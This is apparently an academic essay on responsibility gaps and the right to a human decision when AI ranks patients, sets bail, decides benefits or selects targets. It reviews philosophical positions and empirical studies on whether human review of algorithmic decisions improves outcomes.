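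It isn't clear that this makes matters worse for him. Most people would rather lose a relative to an accident than to someone's contempt, so it is odd to object to a machine because it can't wrong us. The argument does help us reject a bad excuse. A hospital that adopts the program without testing it has wronged its patients, even though the program can't wrong anyone.

### People who act through machines

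Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects Sparrow's premise about the commander. He grants that responsibility requires control. By his definition, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they didn't.

Suppose the hospital's medical director ordered the staff to use the program. By this definition, she did not control whether the woman came last, because a blood test taken an hour later might have changed the ranking. But she did control whether the program ranked the patients, and therefore whether they were exposed to its mistakes. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks control over it is enough. He imagines a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer did not control which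 captive died, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

The killer has bad intentions and the director does not, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to help an injured climber who will otherwise die, although everyone knows the danger. The climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision and may owe the families an apology, but is not to blame unless the decision was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich thinks the knowledge condition is easy to meet as well, since anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong target.

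Himmelreich concludes only that the director is responsible for taking a risk, not for this particular death. He considers three claims that cannot all be true: that she did not control the particular outcome, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for the particular outcome. He rejects the last. Philosophers who think luck can affect what we are responsible for would instead reject the claim that responsibility requires control. On Himmelreich's view, the director can tell the husband why she chose the program over her doctors, who also made mistakes, but not why his wife came last.

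Sven Nyholm reaches a similar view by treating the machine as a junior partner. We hold supervisors responsible for much of what their subordinates do, even though the subordinates make their own choices, and Nyholm proposes to understand people and machines in the same way. The hospital gave the program its task, could monitor the results and could switch it off, so the hospital did the ranking by means of the program. Nyholm admits that he offers no fully worked-out theory. The comparison also depends on how well the hospital supervised the program, and if nobody there ever looked at the results, it implies that somebody should have done so.

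Kiener goes furthest in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In his view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything right. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he called it bad luck and drove on. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. This differs from strict liability, under which people must pay or face punishment whether or not they were at fault, because the driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

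With a driverless truck, Kiener would look to the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. In the hospital, the list would include the developers, the managers who bought the program and the medical director. Kiener says his argument is not conclusive, and many philosophers deny that the blameless driver is responsible in any sense. It is also debatable whether a tester causes a death in the way a driver does. But he describes well what may happen to the husband, who could spend months going from office to office because each owes him part of an answer.

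### Whether a gap would matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. There is none if we can trace the harm to people who are responsible. There is also none if we can't and machines are not fit to be blamed either, because the demand to blame someone was then a mistake. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that we may sometimes hold machines responsible in certain ways.

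This is a good answer to the husband if he insists on a culprit in the careful version of the case, but a poor one to Sparrow. Sparrow said that it is wrong to kill people by a method that leaves nobody responsible, not that a guilty person was going free. His claim could be true even if every demand for a culprit were misguided.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, does address that claim. He accepts that gaps might exist but asks when they would arise. Suppose an engineer sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is, as is anyone who acts recklessly or means to do harm. So a gap can arise only where everyone was careful. Königs then challenges believers in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage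 but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. The hospital case doesn't meet this challenge, because the careless developers are to blame, and the careful ones would have been just as innocent if an ordinary ventilator had failed despite proper testing.

Königs thinks this also answers the worry that gaps would encourage bad behavior. Careless and malicious people would still deserve blame, so they would have the same reasons as before to take care. This is partly right, but blame deters people only if others can find out that they deserve it. If the program is hard to interpret and thirty people worked on it, it may be impossible to tell a careless developer from a careful one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control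 misalignments". The hospital could have either problem. It might be unable to find out who was at fault, or the people who ought to control the ranking might have no power over it. Good records would help only with the first.

Königs has three replies to Sparrow's point about respect. First, saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect, so if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, we should use them. Second, there are other ways to show respect, such as monuments or a minute's silence. Third, what an act expresses depends on convention, which we can change. The first reply is strong, and it also applies to the hospital if the program saves more patients than the doctors would. The second overlooks Sparrow's claim that the relatives should get an answer about why the person died. A monument does not give them that answer, though the medical director might give them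 part of it.

### Remedies in law

A court can order someone to compensate the husband without finding anybody to blame. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Many legal tests also require that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Danaher describes the worry that learning machines will do things nobody could foresee, leaving victims uncompensated. He considers this fairly easy to fix, because legislators can make the manufacturer strictly liable or set up an insurance fund that pays victims directly. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harm even when nobody could prove they were careless. But it doesn't close the retribution gap, because a company can pay compensation under strict liability without admitting fault.

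To fill that gap, some writers look to the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds military leaders responsible for crimes by their troops. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* quotes an American army regulation under which "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". International law ties this responsibility to duties that a commander can fulfill. *Command Responsibility* (2021) cites a treaty provision that requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations and to take steps to prevent violations. By analogy, the executives of a company that releases an autonomous machine would be responsible for what it does. They would know this in advance, which makes it fairer to punish them and gives them a reason to build in safeguards.

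Danaher has doubts about this. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. Many people think this was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are less strict. Under a similarly strict rule, the hospital director could go to prison for a mistake she had no way of discovering. A rule that required some fault would acquit her in the careful version of the case, but the husband would again have nobody to blame. Danaher also warns that harsh rules could delay machines that save lives, and that a loose network of programmers has no commander.

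### Choices with no good option

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and whoever chooses has to sacrifice one, which leaves a moral stain whatever they do. He treats medical triage as perhaps the clearest example, and mentions the doctors who had to allocate ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still has an obligation to save the other.

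Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each has drawbacks. Passing the choice to a machine avoids some of the usual drawbacks of delegation, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for what the machine does. He thinks delegating to machines is only sometimes a good idea, and that some systems make tragic choices worse.

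This could justify using the program to choose between two patients with equally strong claims, where a doctor would otherwise be left wondering whether the wrong one had died. But the woman with asthma had a stronger claim than the other patient, and she lost the bed because of a mistake. The tragic nature of triage doesn't make it good that nobody answers for that mistake. The program also can't relieve the hospital of every hard choice, because someone had to decide that it should rank patients by expected benefit rather than, say, by age or order of arrival. Whoever made that decision did so deliberately, and there is no reason to excuse them.

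### Adding a human approver

Suppose the hospital now puts a human in the loop by having an emergency doctor approve each ranking. If the doctor has thirty seconds per list, sees only names and scores, and has no authority to change the order, the doctor has neither control nor knowledge. The doctor would therefore not be blameworthy for a bad ranking but would still be easy to punish for it, which makes the doctor what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

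Unlike the director, a doctor with enough time, the patients' charts and the authority to reorder the list controls the particular outcome by Himmelreich's definition, because the woman comes last only if the doctor agrees. In the careless version of the case, this doctor could well have saved her. An experienced doctor who saw an asthmatic with severe pneumonia at the bottom of the list would suspect a mistake, and one who approved the list without looking would share the blame.

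Suppose everyone was careful, but an obscure interaction among forty measurements caused the program to produce a wrong ranking, and no reasonable check would have revealed it. The doctor who approved the ranking is then as innocent as everyone else. Requiring human approval therefore makes someone blameworthy only for mistakes that a competent person in that position could have caught. The approver can still be answerable for mistakes nobody could have caught, but it would be unfair to blame them.

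Another difficulty Sparrow raised is that the approver often depends on the machine. He described fighter pilots whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the icon is wrong, it is hard to say that the pilot is responsible for the result. A doctor who reads a summary written by the program is in much the same position. Sparrow also expected militaries to require human approval only temporarily, because weapons that wait for a human will lose to weapons that don't. Hospitals are under less of this pressure because they are not fighting an opponent.

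Matthias considered human approval too and called it the trivial solution. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He wrote that if every such machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far, because a program may detect signs of disease that the expert misses, and the expert may need to check only the surprising results. But his objection is a fair warning to any hospital that buys a program to save its doctors' time and then relies on those doctors to review everything it does.

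Perhaps the approver could agree to be responsible. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether people can take responsibility for harm by AI through a speech act, much as they can give consent by saying so. It seems possible to take on answerability this way. A doctor who says "I will answer for this list" gives the families a right to ask for an explanation. The doctor may also accept liability, as people do when they guarantee a friend's loan. But volunteering to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as a false confession does not.

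If the husband mainly wants an explanation, the medical director may be able to give him a better one than the approver. She had months to study the program and chose to use it, while the approver had a few minutes to review a list. The hospital could make her answerable without having a human approve each ranking. But she never considered his wife's case, and he may feel that somebody should have.

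## Is a person owed a decision by another person?

Suppose the hospital's program was right, and the woman with asthma did have less to gain from an intensive-care bed than anyone else on the list. Then nobody made a mistake, and nobody is to blame. Her husband may still object that no person considered her case before she died. He is objecting to how the decision was made, not to the result, so better software can't meet his objection.

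### Death by algorithm

People most often make this objection about weapons. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The legal news service JURIST quotes his reason, "Machines lack morality and mortality", in *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), and says he urged the UN Human Rights Council to impose a moratorium. In his report, Heyns also questioned whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law.

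A year earlier, Asaro (2012) had argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* for a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that this is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro thinks the duty binds states in peacetime as well as armies at war, so it would cover an armed police robot. Opponents often call killing by such machines "death by algorithm". They think it is degrading for a machine to dispose of a person the way a sorting machine disposes of a faulty part.

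But ordinary killing in war is often no more respectful than killing by autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a trench from ten miles away knows nothing about the men in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons violate human dignity in some senses, but points out that other weapons do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

The word "dignity" is also vague. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) cites a survey that found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions. The paper also mentions a German law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006 because it treated the people on board as objects. A minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired, so human decision-makers can also violate dignity in the German court's sense.

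Asaro's duty requires that someone has judged the killing to be legitimate, whether or not the victim has a dignified death. The gunner's commander makes a judgment like this about the trench, though not about each man in it. An officer who sends a weapon to find and attack targets in a valley for a week makes a much less specific one, because the officer doesn't know whom the weapon will attack. The duty is plausible if it means that nobody should be killed in an attack unless a human has judged the attack to be justified. But appealing to dignity doesn't settle how specific that judgment has to be.

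### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka applies the idea to courts and hospitals, where the decision-maker already has duties to the person affected. The argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply for being a person. Susienka thinks a court can deny a defendant this respect even if it gets the sentence right. Someone has to endorse the sentence for this particular defendant, knowing what it will do to the defendant's life, and bear the weight of having done so. We would worry about a judge who could send someone to prison for life and feel nothing. A program can't bear this weight, and neither does an official who merely reads out the program's answer.

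This describes the husband's complaint better than "dignity" does. It also differs from the demand for someone to blame, because it applies even when there is nothing to blame anyone for.

Susienka also objects that programs judge people by statistics, and says a person deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This objection is less convincing. A doctor who says a drug helps 70 percent of patients with your condition is also reporting on people like you, and judges rely on their experience of earlier defendants. Susienka claims that probabilities give us no information about an individual case, but if that were true, nobody would have a reason to wear a seat belt. A defendant can reasonably demand that the court consider whatever is unusual about the case, but a program might do this better than a tired judge.

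Another argument is that people who stop making decisions lose a chance to question the law. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person has reason to ask whether the law is too harsh. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. In the 1850s, some American jurors refused to convict defendants who had helped slaves escape. A program that applied the Fugitive Slave Act accurately would have convicted those defendants.

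Susienka doubts that letting a human override the program would be enough, because overworked officials will feel pressure to agree with it. But an official who has studied the file, and would have refused to sign if unconvinced, seems to bear the weight of the decision as much as any judge does.

The bigger difficulty is that showing this respect may lead to worse outcomes. If the hospital's program saved two more patients each winter than the doctors would, those two would hardly agree to die so that a doctor could feel the weight of the decision. Susienka concedes that automating a decision may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment should perhaps be allowed an AI judge if they want one. So the duty to bear the moral weight matters, but the person affected can waive it and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

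The claim to a human decision also seems to apply mainly when the decision is unfavorable. Kentucky releases some defendants based on a score and a protocol, and it would be strange for one of them to complain that no judge had deliberated over their release.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Heyns mentioned mortality as well as morality, and a theory about courts rests on a related idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. They think this makes jurors judge in the spirit of "there but for the grace of god" and makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They offer this argument in place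 of the usual case for human judgment, that people catch machines' errors, which they expect "will wear thin as technology evolves". A program has no liberty to lose, so they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when robots can also be defendants.

The theory suits juries well, but many human judges don't fit it. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a juvenile court judge will never be a minor again. A defender of the theory could say that the immigration judge could have been born abroad, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed. But if a judge only has to be able to imagine being the defendant, whether the judge could really become one no longer matters.

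Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters only because it serves other ends, and that courts with AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, we might want human judges to be subject to the law because they could otherwise apply cruel laws without caring. An AI judge has no class interests to protect, and the legislators who write the laws would still have to live under them. This reply works if role-reversibility is a safeguard against bad decisions, but it works less well if role-reversibility is part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe.

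In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They think mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. But an official who reviewed every automated sentence could show mercy.

The theory doesn't require a human in every courtroom role. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson thinks the benefits of automating even the prosecutor might outweigh the loss, because a human judge or jury should still make the final decision. The theory is also hard to extend to medicine. Any doctor may become a patient, but a doctor who reads a scan is not governing anyone, so there is no self-rule to protect.

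### Being heard and given reasons

Huq retells a story by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

To be heard, Taylor needs a chance to say that the record is wrong. Whoever or whatever receives her objection has to be able to understand it and change the result, and the answer has to respond to what she said. An online form with boxes only for her name and income fails this test, and so does a kind clerk who listens but can't correct the record. A language model with the right access and authority could pass by reading her letter, comparing her details with those of the person in the database and replying to each point. So a machine can give people a hearing, at least when the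 purpose is to get the facts right.

Giving reasons is harder. Huq observes that programmers have built software to explain the predictions of other software, and that a defendant without legal training may find a human court just as baffling. But both language models and people can give clear, plausible explanations that don't describe what produced the decision, and people often rationalize what they have already decided. In one way, a program is easier to check than a judge, who would remember the first hearing if asked to decide the same case again. If a program tells Taylor that it refused her because of an old eviction, the agency can delete the eviction from her file and run the program again.

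Taylor might instead accept that the rule applies to her and ask for an exception. She then needs to reach someone with the authority to grant one. A legislature could give that authority to a program, but the program would then decide when to set aside the legislature's own rules. Legislators have good reason to reserve that power for officials they can question and dismiss.

Some people also value being heard by another person for its own sake. Huq suspects that this is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may not share it. He is too dismissive. A family would feel insulted if a hospital had a chatbot tell them that their mother had died, even if the chatbot worded the news perfectly. But he is right that people don't always prefer a human. He points out that a stranger who goes through your failings in public may humiliate you, and that users of Woebot, an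 automated therapist, have said they find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Welfare applicants may feel the same. An agency could satisfy both groups by offering a human hearing to anyone who asks for one.

### Government by algorithm

Taylor's complaint concerns a single decision about one person, while John Danaher raised a complaint on behalf of citizens in general in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Danaher thinks algocracy, or government by algorithm, threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner discusses his argument in "Why Not Rule by Algorithms?" (in the journal issue *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, 2019).

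Danaher builds on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund says that even if experts would govern better than voters, reasonable people can suspect them of hidden biases, for instance because most come from wealthy families. The experts therefore can't justify their power to everyone it affects. Danaher similarly argues that when citizens cannot examine how an algorithm works, they can reasonably suspect it of relying on principles they would reject, so its decisions lack authority.

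Kapelner disagrees. He imagines a set of algorithms that do all the work of government without supervision, and much better than people could. They don't form a single mind, and their makers can't control what they decide. In his view, Estlund's objection has force because experts would rule over their fellow citizens, who would have to give up their equality for a benefit that might never come. But algorithms have no will of their own, so nobody would rule over anybody. Citizens could still suspect that the results would be bad, but they can suspect that of democracy too.

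Kapelner thinks the real problem is the loss of freedom. Suppose a mad scientist implants a chip in my brain that picks my career at random whenever I try to choose one. The scientist has no idea what I will end up doing, so nobody else's will has replaced mine, but I am less free because my own will no longer affects my career. Citizens governed by algorithm would be less free in the same way, because their will would not affect their laws, however good those laws were.

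Kapelner also says that citizens could change the arrangement, though it might take a major effort. People who can vote the algorithms out still have some say, which weakens the comparison and makes his argument most convincing where citizens lack that power.

The question also concerns who makes the rules, not only who applies them to Catherine Taylor. If an elected legislature wrote the conditions for housing assistance and can rewrite them, citizens have had a say in the rules, even if a computer checks each application. The danger is that whoever designs an automated system may settle questions the legislature left open. Suppose a statute requires courts to detain "dangerous" defendants, and a company sells the courts a program that detains everyone with a score above seven. The company has decided how much risk the public must tolerate. But citizens would have no more control if each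 judge applied a personal idea of what "dangerous" means. They would have more if the legislature openly debated and set the cutoff, which would not require a human to decide individual cases.

### Huq's four tests

The best-known legal right to a human decision is in European data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. Huq asks what could justify such a right. He argues that people choose the goals and training data of every program, so a right to human involvement at some stage would always be satisfied. The right means something only if a person has to step in after the machine has classified the individual. He tests four possible justifications and finds that none supports a general right.

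The first is accuracy. American courts interpret the Constitution as requiring procedures with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision in every case. To be justified on this ground, human review would therefore have to reduce errors overall, but Huq reads the evidence as showing that it usually increases them. He considers it a serious problem if a program's errors fall mostly on one race, but points out that humans may distribute their errors just as unfairly while making more of them.

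The second justification is the interests of the person affected. Huq doubts that the law values personal participation for its own sake, since even in criminal trials, most defendants take part through a lawyer. He also denies that the hope for mercy can support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. The remaining interest is in correcting mistakes like the one about Taylor, perhaps by letting only people who have been refused something appeal to a human. Huq answers that for every Catherine Taylor, there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who was rightly refused but wins her appeal. The people who appeal may be those with money and education rather than those with the best cases. Where the law lists in advance which facts count, an applicant may have nothing relevant to add. And if the program lacks important information, collecting it about everyone would be better than helping only those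 who complain.

These are good reasons not to assume that appeals are harmless, but they don't show that appeals do more harm than good. Much depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Wrongly refusing a family somewhere to live may well be worse than wrongly housing one, even though, as Huq says, an undeserved benefit uses money that a needier family could have had. The same may not be true of wrongly detaining a defendant and wrongly releasing one who then commits a violent crime. Improving the program also takes time. In Michigan, the people whom MIDAS falsely accused of fraud needed someone to stop the deductions from their wages that month, and a better program the next year would have helped them little.

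Huq's third test concerns the quality of the decision. He answers the argument that the state must act for reasons by saying that the state often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a program's designers have already built their reasons into it. He finds some merit in the argument that the state must treat people as individuals, which he explains with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on its color at that moment, while someone who only knows how the screensaver works would have the same evidence whatever the color was.

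Courts that punished people on statistical evidence would give them no reason to obey the law, since their odds of being punished would be the same either way. But Huq thinks such evidence is acceptable for predictions, which is what governments mostly use these programs for. A program can also examine evidence about one individual, and a human can rely on statistics. The laptop example is therefore a reason to be careful about evidence of guilt, whether a human or a program weighs it.

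The fourth justification is the wider effect of human decisions. A person in the loop slows the state down, which could be valuable if armed drones would otherwise make killing too easy. Human judges can also adapt the law to new circumstances, and a right to a human decision might limit the power of governments and large companies. Huq accepts that some of these effects could be good, but he sees them as reasons to design institutions in a certain way. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely on scattered individuals to bring them about by exercising a right. If companies have too much power, he would rather break that power up.

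Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This would require at least sound training data and adherence to industry standards. Taylor would then have a complaint if the background check was badly designed, but not just because it got her case wrong.

His conclusion covers only decisions that the state makes in large numbers and that machines can make by prediction, which excludes much of what happens at trials. He also says that machines should not decide questions with an ethical component, because they can't do so effectively and won't be able to in the foreseeable future. His conclusion therefore largely doesn't apply to jury trials, where role-reversibility is most plausible. But he bases the exception for ethical questions on the limits of the technology, and language models have since become good at identifying moral considerations. Keeping the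 exception however good machines become would require another argument, such as role-reversibility or the duty to bear the moral weight.

### Replacing the right

Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), examines the aims of the European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency instead, by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" and giving them better ways to shape and contest automated decisions. For housing assistance, this could mean that tenants help choose the criteria before the agency buys a program, that applicants can challenge a refusal, and that elected officials can withdraw the program.

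This would help with problems that a reviewer of single cases can't solve, such as a cutoff that is too strict for everyone. But a legal right can fail even if the moral claim behind it is sound. If an agency can comply by having a clerk sign each refusal, the right may fail because people don't get the decision they were owed. A human may also have to hear any challenge to a decision, so the person affected would still get a human decision, but later.

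### Deciders, appeals and explanations

These arguments for a human decider are strongest in criminal trials. A conviction for a serious crime condemns the defendant on behalf of citizens who live under the same law, and someone should bear the weight of sending a person to prison. A right to appeal to a human would not be an adequate substitute, because the state would already have condemned the defendant before any person had judged the case, and some defendants would never appeal. Hardly any of this applies to a speeding fine, where a camera and a right to a hearing seem good enough.

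The dead can't appeal either, so Asaro's duty calls for a human judgment before an attack.

A program can decide applications for support such as disability benefits or housing assistance by applying rules that a legislature has made, and it can process objections about the facts. Someone whose application succeeds doesn't need a human involved. But anyone who loses something vital should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to correct the result or make an exception.

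In intensive care, there may be no time for an appeal. If doctors can review the rankings without causing other patients' deaths, the husband can fairly say that one of them should have thought about his wife. If they can't, he is still owed an explanation from a person, ideally the medical director.

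## Do human reviewers make machine decisions better?

If doctors review the hospital's rankings, they will correct some of the program's mistakes and add some of their own. Huq thinks human review usually adds more errors than it removes. Whether he is right about a particular system depends on how often it is wrong and how well reviewers can tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

### The break-even point

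Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them, or 5 percent, wrong. A reviewer who wrongly changes 3 percent of the 9,500 correct decisions adds 285 errors, and so must correct more than 285 of the original 500, or 57 percent, to reduce the total number of errors. If the program gets only 2 percent wrong, the same reviewer adds 294 errors and has only 200 to correct, so the review increases the total even if the reviewer corrects all 200.

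The table gives the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer must correct to break even.

| Machine's error rate | If f is 1 percent | If f is 3 percent | If f is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 27 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 percent | 57 percent | Impossible |
| 2 percent | 49 percent | Impossible | Impossible |
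| 1 percent | 99 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

As a machine improves, its reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to wrongly override. The same reviewers can therefore improve the decisions of one version of a system and worsen those of the next. A clerk who approves everything never overrides the machine, so c and f are both zero. This wastes the clerk's time but doesn't make the decisions worse, because only overriding correct decisions does that.

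Some errors do more harm than others. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done K times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds, the condition becomes K × c × e > f × (1 − e). Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all refusals of housing assistance, 2 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewer can only turn refusals into grants. A reviewer who catches half the wrongful refusals and mistakenly overturns 3 percent of the correct ones (f) grants assistance to 100 families who were wrongly refused and 294 who don't qualify. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least three times as bad as a wrongful grant should want this review, even though it nearly doubles the number of errors.

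### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human in the loop does.

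The researchers express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People did considerably better with the AI than without it (g = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), and the gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27).

Anyone deciding whether to require human review needs to know how a person and an AI together compare with the AI alone. The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but the two together did better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46).

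Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was 17 points above the AI alone. Since the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

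These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but even with more capable AI, the pair still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). But only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and many of the tasks had little in common with sentencing or triage.

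Two of the older findings now look less secure. In the earlier experiments, human-AI pairs did best, compared with either partner working alone, when the human was the stronger partner. The 2026 analysis found that pairs did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was stronger. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the earlier experiments, but in the newer ones they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

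### Radiologists with an AI's estimate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated why people fail to benefit from a machine that is better than they are, using 227 radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the radiologists against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

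The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average distance from the specialists' assessment by 4 percent.

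Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the two estimates as independent. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and then learns that the AI suspects disease may count this as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same shadow. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer.

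The AI was a 2019 image classifier that could not read a patient's notes, so the comparison of its skill with the radiologists' is out of date. The finding about how people combine advice with their own opinion may hold for longer, because it doesn't depend on that classifier's weaknesses. But radiologists would add less to the decisions of an AI that could read the notes.

### Judges who override an algorithm

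Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied human review outside the laboratory, using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it. They did so in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

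A judge who overrides the algorithm may simply be more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate this from skill, the researchers compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm scored as least risky, and asked which group would more often miss court or be arrested again. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random.

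At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

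Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, which would make it hard for a court to let only those judges override the algorithm. As a group, the better judges were similar to the others in politics and experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

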